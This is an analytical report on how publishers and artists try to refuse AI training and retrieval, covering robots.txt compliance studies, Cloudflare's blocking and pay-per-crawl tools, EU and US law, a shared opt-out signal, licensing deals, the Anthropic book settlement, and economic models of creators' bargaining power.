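In IPTC's count, 38.5% of publishers use robots.txt to bar the crawler run by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. That is slightly more than bar GPTBot, but for most of them the rule may have had no effect. The test could identify only crawlers that gave their real names, so it would have missed any crawler disguised as an ordinary browser.

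Kim and colleagues watched a larger group of bots for *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025). They changed the rules on their own institution's websites in stages, from asking bots to wait between requests to barring them completely, and over 40 days they recorded what 130 self-declared bots did. For the complete ban, they measured compliance like this:

```
compliance = requests for robots.txt / all requests
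```

A bot that reads the file and leaves scores 1. One that reads the file and then fetches nine pages scores 0.1.

Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Part of the reason may be that a slow crawler can obey a rule to wait between requests without ever reading it. Crawlers that businesses use to study search rankings complied most, followed closely by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. This surprised the researchers because press reports had suggested the opposite. But bots within each category varied a great deal. Some complied poorly although their operators had promised to obey, and others complied fairly well without such a promise.

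*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) cites more recent data from ScalePost, a company that tracks more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to these sites in 30 days, and only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. That is still 1.5 million requests, or nearly 1,000 per site per day. Each crawler needs to request the file only about once a day, because the standard advises crawlers not to rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours. The low percentage therefore doesn't imply that the crawlers neglected the file, but it also can't show whether they then fetched pages that the file put off limits.

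### Fetches made for a user

Crawlers that fetch a page because somebody asked a chatbot about it are less likely to obey robots.txt now than when Liu and colleagues tested them. At that time, OpenAI stated in its documentation that ChatGPT-User would respect the file, and it did. The company has since warned that the rules may not apply. According to Fox's *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (2026), most of these fetchers ignore robots.txt, and site owners who want to keep them out have to block them at the server. Tests of voluntary compliance therefore go out of date when a company changes its policy.

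AI companies can argue that a chatbot fetching a page for a user is acting like a web browser, which has never had to read robots.txt. Publishers can answer that the chatbot's user doesn't see the site's advertisements or its invitation to subscribe.

In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of evading blocks. Cloudflare's engineers had registered new domains that no search engine listed, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity about their contents. Perplexity answered in detail. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program posing as the Chrome browser. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped. Perplexity replied that it had been acting for users and that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. Cloudflare had an interest in the result because it sells protection against bots,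 but its use of new domains made the findings hard to dismiss.

### What artists knew and could do

Even when crawlers obey robots.txt, it protects only owners who know how to use it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. Once the researchers explained it, many wanted to use it against AI crawlers, though most did not trust AI companies to respect it. They were too pessimistic about the largest American companies' training crawlers, at least at the time, but largely right about Bytespider.

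The researchers also examined more than 1,100 professional artists' websites and the services that host them, and concluded that artists often lacked the control they needed as well as the knowledge. Few sites had adopted simpler alternatives. In October 2024, 17 of the 10,000 most popular domains carried the "noai" tag that DeviantArt proposed. Developers have little reason to write software that looks for a tag so few sites use.

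### What a fully obeyed opt-out misses

An opt-out can't undo past training, which leaves content "baked into the models", as Fox puts it. A company may also keep the pages it has already collected and train its next model on them. A robots.txt rule has no date, so the developer decides whether a new refusal applies to pages collected earlier. The team behind Apertus voluntarily applied refusals to crawls from as far back as 2013.

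Opting out is harder when other websites hold copies of a work. In May 2024 OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool meant to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video across many sources and apply the creator's preference to them. OpenAI promised it by 2025 but had not released it when that year began. Such a tool would attach the refusal to the work instead of the web address, but it would need a reliable way to establish who owns each work and to recognise it after someone had cropped or paraphrased it.

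A developer can also obtain pages without sending its own crawler. According to Abu-Fadel, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent publishers, told Digiday that AI companies have not promised to avoid Common Crawl or to stop buying material from third-party scrapers. OpenAI may therefore still get data from a site that blocks GPTBot, through a scraper the site's owner doesn't know about.

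Search indexes create a similar problem for retrieval. Anthropic's Claude searches the web through Brave, so a site whose owner blocks ClaudeBot may still appear in Claude's answers. Fox explains that blocking Google's search crawler also blocks Brave, so an owner who blocks Googlebot may unintentionally remove their site from Claude's answers.

Sasson's publication, Technical SEO News, reports that Meta's terms from 30 October 2026 give it the right to crawl and train on the website of any business that uses its products. A shop with a Facebook page may therefore have agreed to training under Meta's terms while opting out on its own website. The publication advises site owners to block Meta's training crawler.

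### Cloudflare's blocks, signals and prices

A company that carries a website's traffic can refuse a crawler's request, which robots.txt can't do. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to admit AI crawlers. Its customers can block these crawlers without maintaining their own list of names.

Blocking crawlers is stronger than asking them to stay away, but Liu and colleagues found that blocking services relied on incomplete lists and that active blocking could not stop training by Google, Meta and the data company Webz.io. In Google's case, Googlebot fetches a page once, and Google may use that copy for both search and AI. Google-Extended makes no requests, so a server cannot block it. The site owner can either block Googlebot and disappear from search, or admit it and trust Google to respect the stated preference.

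Site owners can easily choose the wrong Cloudflare setting. According to Fox, choosing "Block" for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from reading the site for search. An owner who wants to refuse training but stay in search has to choose "Disallow AI Training", which only states a preference. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for attaching payment to access, describes Cloudflare as making small sites choose between allowing training and losing discoverability.

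The managed robots.txt file takes the work of writing the preference away from the owner. Cloudflare adds rules against named AI crawlers and keeps them up to date. Since September 2025 it has also offered Content Signals, its line for separate choices on search, training and retrieval. An owner can allow search and refuse training like this:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

Few sites in the available counts have adopted either tool. Of the 569 startup websites Mehri and colleagues checked in October 2026, 26 (4.6%) had a Content-Signal line and one had Cloudflare's managed section. Startups want publicity, so they are a poor guide to what newspapers do. But Lawenda also found low uptake of the managed file among the Central European sites he studied. Mehri and colleagues did not test whether any AI system reads the Content-Signal line.

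In July 2025 Cloudflare also began a private trial of "pay per crawl". The process has four steps:

1. A crawler that has registered with Cloudflare requests a page, with a cryptographic signature that proves who operates it.
2. Cloudflare replies with the web's error code 402, "Payment Required", and the price the owner has set.
3. If the operator is willing to pay, the crawler repeats the request and states that it accepts the price.
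4. Cloudflare delivers the page, bills the operator and passes the money to the owner.

In the trial, an owner set one price for the whole site, so a year-long investigation cost the same as the cookie policy. Charging per request also suits retrieval better than training. A chatbot may fetch a popular article thousands of times, but a developer needs only one copy for training. At one cent a page, a newspaper would receive $10,000 for a million articles, and the developer could train every later model on them without paying again. Developers also don't have to pay for pages that are available in a free archive.

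### The European opt-out

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. The rule works as follows:

1. Copying a protected work normally requires the permission of whoever holds the rights, and a developer has to copy works to train a model on them.
2. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of digital material. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for this purpose, including companies.
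3. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The developer then needs a licence.
4. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

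Article 3 of the directive has a separate exception for scientific research by universities and similar bodies, and rightholders can't opt out of it. Even where rightholders have made no reservation, the mining exception doesn't cover every use. In November 2025 a Munich court held that it did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

The directive leaves courts to interpret "machine-readable", which matters to owners who state their refusal only in a site's terms. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the LAION-5B dataset, which had copied one of his pictures from an agency's website. The site's terms banned automated programs. LAION won in September 2024 under the research exception, but the judges suggested that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since AI can now understand them. The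 appeal court upheld the result in December 2025, but held that the agency's terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy.

On that reasoning, the same sentence could be invalid as a reservation of rights against a crawler from 2021 but valid against one from 2026. Owners would still be unwise to rely on such a sentence, because they might have to prove in court what software could do on the day of the copying.

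A robots.txt file can also fail to reserve a publisher's rights. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court considered a claim by several publishers, including DPG Media, against a news-monitoring service called HowardsHome. The publishers had barred some AI crawlers by name, but not HowardsHome's, and the court held that they had not validly reserved their rights against the company. A list of banned crawlers therefore leaves gaps in legal as well as technical protection, and a rule that covers all crawlers is safer.

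The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI reduces some of this uncertainty. Its signatories, which Cooper says include most of the largest American and European model developers, commit to following sites' machine-readable preferences. Meta refused to sign. A site owner usually can't check whether even a signatory complies, because developers keep their training data private and the owner can't tell from a crawler's visit what the company did with the page.

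### Weaker rules elsewhere

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3). Whether a company may train on copyrighted work without permission depends on fair use, a doctrine under which judges weigh factors such as the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. An opt-out does not settle that question in advance. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI, by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt file, had broken the law against circumventing technical locks. The judge reasoned that the file is only a request that crawlers stay out and doesn't control access.

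OpenAI therefore has reason to say that it honours opt-outs in the United States voluntarily. On 30 October 2026, it promised to honour the new shared signal and published a statement titled "Fair use benefits everyone".

Regulators can sometimes use other kinds of law, such as privacy law. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the order at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object. The result helped people whose personal data Meta held, but it did not protect newspaper articles.

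Britain used competition law to address publishers' complaint that they couldn't stay in Google's search results without also supplying its AI answers. According to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*, Google told the Competition and Markets Authority in March 2026 that it was developing controls for this. By June the authority had imposed a binding requirement, and Google was launching a test version of a switch that lets site owners keep their content out of AI search features. Google-Extended, a control Google had offered for years, does not affect these features. The order suggests that a regulator can get a dominant company to offer a choice it has not offered voluntarily.

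### The shared signal of October 2026

The training signal that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed can also make exceptions for parts of a site. Kelley's draft gives this example, which Rijo quotes:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The ordinary robots.txt rules apply, so a participating company may train only on the press kit. A site with no such group has expressed no preference, which was true of every existing website on the day Kelley published the draft.

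The group doesn't keep any crawler out. Sasson points out that a training crawler that honours it still requests the page, so an owner who objects to the server load also needs a block or a rule that names the crawler. Sasson advises keeping the old rules in any case until the companies honour the signal.

| Company | When it will honour the signal | Effect outside training |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | None, since AI answers have a separate setting |
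| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of Gemini answers based on web pages |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | None announced |
| Anthropic | Already building support, with no date for completion | None announced |
| Meta | No commitment | |

In its developer changelog, Google describes its support as an "intention". Kelley told the IETF's mailing list that Anthropic "has already started implementing support for this draft". OpenAI calls the signal a "voluntary effort" and says it concerns "foundational generative AI training". The company has promised more details. It will need to explain whether that phrase includes post-training, and what happens if a site bars GPTBot but allows training under the shared name, or the reverse.

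The signal affects Gemini answers because Google will treat it as a block on Google-Extended, which covers training and retrieval together. Microsoft has separated the two. It says that owners can make choices "about training, grounding [retrieval], or both while remaining eligible for Bing search results" (announcement quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*). An intermediate setting lets Microsoft's own products, such as Copilot, use a page but withholds it from the retrieval service it sells to other businesses.

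Sasson warns that once Microsoft finds a preference from its new system anywhere on a site, it will ignore the older "noarchive" and "nocache" tags on all the site's pages. A newspaper that converted only its sports section in February could therefore lose the protection on its politics pages. From 1 March, pages without a new preference will be open to retrieval by default. Microsoft will offer a temporary setting from 15 December 2026 to sites that still use the old tags.

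Kelley's draft takes its definition of training from Keller and Thomson's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026), a separate, unfinished IETF document. Cooper writes that the working group had also provisionally agreed on most of a definition of search, so the companies could have let owners allow search and refuse training in the same place. The group is still arguing over how to define retrieval. *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (IETF, 2025) says that the IETF set up the group in January 2025 and had reported by June that the group was close to finishing.

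Retrieval may matter more than training to a publisher that depends on web traffic. *terms.txt* cites research by the Pew Research Center on 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. When an AI summary appeared, users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to the results page and on a source cited in the summary in only 1%. When no summary appeared, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, since they may appear mostly for questions that need only a short answer. A training opt-out would not recover any readers lost to the summaries, even if every company honoured it.

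Publishers' representatives also object to the companies' decision to back a draft before the IETF had reviewed it. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on publishing standards, called that decision "the antithesis" of the standards process, according to Abu-Fadel. Springer also dislikes the default, which permits training when a publisher states no preference. Bannister called the signal "window dressing", though he accepted that it was one more tool.

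The signal might be most useful in Europe. It addresses every developer at once, so it seems to avoid the mistake that lost the publishers their case in Amsterdam. A court would still have to decide whether stating a "preference", the word the draft uses, amounts to expressly reserving a right. If it does, the signal could bind companies that never agreed to honour it, including Meta. A Meta spokesperson has said only that the company strongly supports publishers' ability to express their preferences.

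## 2023 to 2026: What refusal has won from developers

AI developers have made several concessions since 2023, but refusal was seldom the only reason. The table lists the main concessions. The last column is a judgement, because companies rarely explain why they gave way.

| Concession | Who benefits | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Stability AI left registered images out of the training data for two models | Artists, stock-photo companies and art platforms | Refusal, organised through a registry |
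| OpenAI licensed newspapers' articles | Newspaper owners | Commerce, helped by blocking and threats to sue |
| Google and OpenAI licensed Reddit's posts | Reddit | Commerce |
| Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over pirated books | Authors and publishers | Litigation |
| Meta made it easier for Brazilians to object to training on their posts | Facebook and Instagram users | Regulation |
| Google introduced a switch that keeps a site out of its AI search features | Site owners | Regulation, by Britain's competition authority |
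| Four companies backed a shared opt-out signal | Site owners | Unclear, since years of blocking and European law both pushed towards it |

Stability AI's promise is the clearest success for refusal alone. The company gave up some pictures but no money, and the artists received no payment.

### Licences for newspapers

Some newspapers that license their content to OpenAI use robots.txt to allow its crawlers and block those of its competitors. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti name six: the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*. News Corp owns the first three, so the six files reflect the decisions of only four owners.

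These publishers seem to use blocking to protect what they sell, since a developer has less reason to pay for articles that its competitors can copy for free. But the files don't show that blocking persuaded OpenAI to pay. It may have paid to get articles for ChatGPT's search results, or to avoid being sued. In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that licences deter litigation and keep disputes over permission away from courts and regulators. If so, developers are paying partly for legal safety, and publishers might not be able to charge as much if courts sided with developers.

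That would also explain why only some people benefit from refusing. A blogger can block the same crawlers as the *Wall Street Journal*, but a blogger poses little legal threat to OpenAI, which also has little to gain from negotiating over one blog.

### The $1.5 billion settlement

The largest payment came from a lawsuit that the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors filed against Anthropic in 2024 for using pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". A trial that December would have set the damages, which could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic instead settled for $1.5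 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026.

The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). Every title gets the same amount, regardless of sales. The author and publisher each get half unless they choose another split (Penguin Random House's *Bartz v Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors*). Educational books follow a separate approach (Bloomberg Law's *Authors Detail Plan to Split Share of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Deal* (2025)). The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million and received a little over $101 million.

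The first payments, of $2,203.56 per book, were due in the week of 23 November 2026 (Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*). That is about 70% of a total of roughly $3,150 per book, or $1,575 for an author who splits it evenly with a publisher. The rest depends on a deposit that Anthropic must make within 30 days of its stock market listing that month.

Many authors got nothing, because the settlement covers only books that Anthropic downloaded from pirate sites in 2021 and 2022. Even then, according to Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Post Webinar QA* (2025), a book might not qualify if it had no US copyright registration at the time or no standard book number. A self-published poet who never registered a collection could therefore miss out, even if Anthropic copied it from the same pirate library as a bestseller. The number of authors affected is hard to tell because the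 7 million files included many duplicates.

Withholding data played no visible part in this payment. A robots.txt file could not have stopped Anthropic, because the company took the books from pirate libraries. Under Alsup's ruling, the authors also could not refuse training on a copy that a developer had acquired lawfully. The payment compensated them for piracy and doesn't establish that developers must pay for training.

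Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and they may disagree with it. Some authors and publishers turned down the settlement and are suing Anthropic separately. The Romance Studio reports that Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, and that the settlement covers only its conduct up to 25 August 2025. Anthropic can therefore still be sued over anything it did later.

### Model values and safety

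All these concessions concern money, permission or access. None is a case of refusal changing a developer's decisions about what values a model should express or how safely it should behave.

The QuitGPT boycott came closer than most campaigns to making demands about model values, since it called for limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But even if OpenAI had agreed to every demand, it would have restricted what customers could do with its models without necessarily changing how it trained them.

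One reason may be that payment is easier to negotiate. OpenAI can pay *Le Monde* for its articles without affecting its agreement with anyone else. If OpenAI changed how ChatGPT discusses immigration at *Le Monde*'s request, the change would affect every user, and *Bild* might want the opposite. The public would also have good reason to object if newspaper owners could trade their archives for influence over the views a chatbot expresses.

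Licences could still contain conditions on a chatbot's behaviour, such as how it quotes or credits an article. Radsch describes licensing as a form of private governance because the contracts set the permitted uses. Outsiders rarely see the full terms, so they can't check whether licences include conditions on behaviour.

### Why creators give in one at a time

Two theoretical models published in 2025 help explain why refusal is hard to sustain and show which conditions matter, though neither uses data from real negotiations.

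In *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) model a platform that hosts creators and runs an AI system that competes with them for the same audience. Each creator decides how much good work to produce and how much of it to share with the AI. The platform divides a fraction of its AI revenue among creators in proportion to how much they share.

The model makes four important assumptions:

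- The AI can't produce anything unless somebody shares.
- Creators can enforce a refusal, so the platform never takes their work anyway.
- The size of the audience depends only on the human work.
- The audience divides its attention between the creators and the AI in proportion to the quality of what each offers.

If the total value of the audience is 1, a creator's income before costs is:

```
income = x(1 + αρs) / (X + αB + αxs)
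```

*x* is the creator's own content, *X* is everyone's content, including the creator's, and *B* is the content that other people share. α (alpha) is how efficiently the AI turns shared content into quality, and ρ (rho) is the fraction of AI revenue that the platform pays out. *s* is 1 if the creator shares everything and 0 if the creator refuses. The creator can also share only some content, but this is never better than the best of those two options.

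Sharing increases the top of the fraction by a proportion αρ, because the platform pays the creator. It increases the bottom by a proportion αx/(X + αB), because the AI becomes a stronger competitor. The creator gains if the first increase is larger, so the condition for sharing is:

```
ρ > x / (X + αB)
```

When all others refuse, *B* is 0 and the condition becomes ρ > x/X, so a creator gains by sharing if the platform's payout rate exceeds that creator's share of all the content. Any rate above 10% is enough with ten equal creators, and any rate above 0.1% is enough with a thousand.

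The table shows this for ten equal creators when the platform pays out 20% and α is 1. Each figure is a percentage of the audience's total value.

| Who shares | Each creator who shares | Each creator who refuses | The platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | | 10.0% | 0% |
| One creator | 10.9% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Nine creators | 6.3% | 5.3% | 37.9% |
| Everybody | 6.0% | | 40.0% |

The first creator to share gains 0.9 points, and each of the other nine loses the same amount. The others then have even more reason to share, because the AI is now taking some of their audience whether or not they share. All ten end up with 6% each instead of 10%, although each made the best choice available. Keinan and Ben-Porat compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

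These figures are for a fixed level of creator output. In the full model, creators also adjust how much they produce, and the platform chooses the payout rate that is best for it. The researchers consider it desirable for everyone to share willingly, partly because nobody's work is then taken without consent. But the creators in this example lose 40% of their income even though they consent.

Large creators hold out longer. A creator with 40% of the content would refuse any rate below 40% if nobody else shared, because its own work would make the AI a serious competitor. If everybody else had already shared, it would accept any rate above 25%. This is consistent with the largest websites blocking AI crawlers more often than small ones, although that could also be because large sites have more lawyers and more to sell.

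By the same formula, if five of the ten creators formed a union, deciding together and sharing their income, they would count as one creator with half the content. As long as the other five refused, the platform would have to pay out more than 50% to persuade the union. If all ten decided together, no rate below 100% would be enough.

In practice, creators are in a weaker position than in the model. A developer that has old copies of their work still has material to train on if they refuse, and competition from the AI reduces their income even if they all refuse from now on. But an AI system could also bring in new readers or viewers, and sharing might then leave everyone better off.

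### When the developer can go elsewhere

Creators also lose power if a developer can replace what they withhold. Taitler, Madmon and colleagues (2025), in *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor*, model a firm, such as a publisher, that competes for users with an AI developer. The firm first decides what fraction *a* of its data to share. The developer then decides how much data *x* to buy from outside experts, at a cost of *c* per unit. If all the users together are worth 1 to either side, the two companies earn:

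```
firm:        (1 − a)(1 − x) + m·a
developer:   1 − (1 − a)(1 − x) − c·x − m·a
```

The developer pays the firm a price *m* per unit of shared data, which is negative if the firm pays the developer. A user stays with the firm only if the developer got the relevant information from neither the firm nor the experts. The model assumes that experts can supply everything the firm could, that the developer can't hold more than one full dataset, and that the developer must accept whatever the firm offers.

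In the researchers' example, expert data costs 0.32 per unit and the firm has to *pay* 0.1 per unit to share its own. If the firm refuses, the developer buys all its data from experts, takes all the users and earns 0.68, while the firm earns nothing.

The firm does better by sharing 68% of its data. It then has only 32% of the users left, so each further unit of expert data would win the developer users worth 0.32, which is what the unit costs. The developer therefore stops buying expert data. After paying the developer 0.068, the firm is left with 0.252, and the developer earns 0.748. Taitler and colleagues call this surprising because the firm pays a competitor to take its data.

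If the developer instead had to pay the firm 0.1 per unit, the firm would still share 68%, but the developer would earn 0.612, less than the 0.68 it could get by relying on experts. The developer would reject this contract if it could, but the model requires it to accept. In this example, refusing to share gives the firm no power to charge any fee.

The result reverses if expert data costs more than 1 per unit, because the developer would then lose money by replacing the firm, so the firm could refuse and keep every user. Developers do pay newspapers for licences, which suggests either that they can't easily replace the newspapers or that they are paying for something else, such as protection from lawsuits. Taitler and colleagues also study versions in which the experts' data only partly overlaps with the firm's. This is probably closer to how news works, since a freelancer can write a good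 explanation of inflation but can't supply a newspaper's interview with a minister.

### What blocking costs a news site

Refusing may also cost a publisher readers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, compared visits to 30 large news sites, including CNN, the *New York Times* and ESPN. Twenty-four of them blocked AI crawlers at some point, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because they did so at different times, the researchers could compare each one with sites that had not yet blocked, or never did:

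```
effect = change at sites that blocked − change at sites that had not
```

The analysis uses the logarithm of weekly visits to measure proportional changes, and covers the 12 weeks before and 6 weeks after each block. The main comparison ends before May 2024, when Google introduced AI summaries in its search results.

| Source of traffic figures | Estimated effect on log visits | 95% confidence interval |
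|---|---|---|
| SimilarWeb | −0.074 | −0.141 to −0.007 |
| Semrush | −0.069 | −0.145 to 0.007 |
| Comscore, a panel of US households | −0.065 | −0.150 to 0.021 |

An effect of −0.074 is a fall of about 7%. For a site the size of CNN, which had 6.75 billion visits in 2023, that would be about 9 million fewer visits a week.

The December 2025 version of the paper used monthly data and put the loss much higher, at 23% of all visits and 14% of visits by people. The revised version uses weekly data and a short period after each block. Because the estimate changed so much with the method, even the 7% is a rough guide.

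The three sources give similar estimates, but only SimilarWeb's interval excludes zero, and its figures may include some bot visits. Comscore tracks people, but its results vary with the statistical method. One alternative method gave a statistically significant fall of about 6%, and another gave a statistically insignificant fall of about 2%.

Zhao and Berman tested several other explanations. Traffic was not already falling at the sites that went on to block, and 19 of the 24 made no other change to their robots.txt files around that time. When they assigned the blocks to random dates, the effect mostly disappeared. These are good checks, but they can't fully make up for having so few sites. The 30 include several sports sites, whose traffic varies by season, and several owned by News Corp, which may have made one decision for all of them.

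It is also unclear why readers would leave so quickly. The researchers suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked sites less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them. But blocking a training crawler doesn't change models that are already trained, so an effect within six weeks would have to come mainly from live retrieval. The researchers also say AI services sent publishers few visitors before May 2024.

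The comparison may also exaggerate the loss if readers moved from one site to another. If a newspaper lost 4% of its visits after blocking and its competitors gained 3%, the estimated loss would be about 7%.

The loss may not last, since the estimates are no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. It also seems to affect mainly the largest publishers. For sites ranked between 101st and 500th, Zhao and Berman estimated a small gain that could easily be due to chance. A local newspaper may therefore lose little by refusing, though it also has less to bargain with. Blocking could lead to larger losses now than in 2023, because many more people get their news through AI search. Zhao and Berman note that some publishers may accept a short-term loss in the hope of a stronger position in later licence negotiations.

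### What developers use instead

Stored crawls are the easiest substitute for blocked data, since a new block doesn't affect them, but they age. *Web Data Diminishes*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, predicts that some large datasets will shrink and become less up to date. A model can learn grammar nearly as well from a 2022 crawl as from a new one, but it can't learn from that crawl who won an election in 2026. Developers may also get around blocks. Reddit has accused Perplexity of collecting Reddit posts through Google's search results.

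Licences give developers recent text and reduce the risk of a lawsuit, but somebody has to negotiate each one, which is practical for Reddit or News Corp but not for millions of small websites. The largest technology companies can also train on what their own users post. Radsch cites Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft's LinkedIn and GitHub, and Google's YouTube. Many platforms changed their terms to permit this without explicitly telling users, and left training on by default. However, social posts are a poor replacement for medical journals, and a new company has no users whose posts it can train on.

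Developers can also buy books. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that buys its copies avoids the claim that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion. At an assumed $20 each, the 482,000 books in the settlement would cost less than $10 million, plus the cost of scanning. Publishers can't easily stop a company from buying their books in a shop. But books take months or years to publish and don't contain the everyday questions and answers found on a forum. Courts in other countries may also rule differently on training on them.

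Synthetic data, meaning text generated by a model, requires no permission from a publisher. It suits subjects in which a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming. A model can't generate an accurate account of last night's council meeting unless somebody gives it the facts. Training on a model's output can also pass on that model's political leanings.

Paid experts can write exactly what a developer lacks, such as difficult chemistry problems with worked solutions. But their writing costs far more per page than crawled text, and experts with rare knowledge can also refuse.

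None of these substitutes can easily supply original local reporting, which has to be recent and comes from few sources. By refusing, local newspapers could withhold something that developers can't replace. But these newspapers are often small, and a developer may decide that it can do without them.

### Whether dearer data helps the richest companies

A common objection to refusal is that it may strengthen the companies it is meant to restrain. *Web Data Diminishes* describes the fear that soon only wealthy developers will be able to afford recent, high-quality text from the web. If the *Washington Post* lets OpenAI crawl its site and blocks everyone else, a university that obeys robots.txt loses access to articles that OpenAI can still collect. The *Post* might sell the university a licence too, but the university may not be able to afford it.

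Radsch's analysis makes the problem look worse. Google, for example, can combine licensed text with search queries, YouTube videos and feedback from people who use its AI products, and each helps it make better use of the others. It can also easily afford to pay for news. An open project such as Apertus, the Swiss model that honours opt-outs, has no comparable source of user data.

Radsch cites other scholars who think this advantage is limited, because developers can replace many kinds of data and additional data brings diminishing returns. Apertus and the models trained only on openly licensed text also show that a developer can build a useful model without paying publishers. So far, expensive data seems more likely to keep small developers behind the leaders than to shut them out.

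Open projects often bear the cost of providing free data. One AI company's crawler downloaded 73 terabytes from Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, and the bandwidth cost the service $5,000. Blocking AI crawlers then saved it $1,500 a month.

Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* argues that most AI companies would gain from clear, enforceable rules on data, even if they had to pay more for training text. These companies also sell text, and competitors can train cheaper models on it, so rules that protected authors from copying could protect AI companies too.

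The newsletter illustrates this with invented numbers. An American company stands to lose $5 billion in contracts to a competitor that has copied its model. New rules would save the contracts but require the company to pay $2 billion for past use of people's data and $1 billion in extra data costs, leaving it $2 billion ahead.

The example works only if governments can enforce the rules against the competitor, which may be in another country. The rules would also do little for small developers, who would have to pay for the public's text. Some of them depend on training with larger models' output, and they would lose that cheap alternative. The company that gains in the example is already large, with $5 billion in contracts at risk.

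The newsletter's suggestions for protecting open knowledge address this more directly. Communities could still choose to publish work for anyone to use, and governments could give some organisations, perhaps universities or non-profits, clear permission to train on Common Crawl. The newsletter also recommends that creators bargain as groups, which would ease the problem in Keinan and Ben-Porat's model.

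An exemption for non-profits would need limits on how the data could be used afterwards. LAION's copying counted as research in the German case, but Stability AI still used LAION's dataset commercially. If companies could do the same under a new exemption, they would get the text free, and publishers would have little left to sell. Barring all commercial use would protect publishers' licences but exclude start-ups, which are among the companies most likely to compete with the largest developers.
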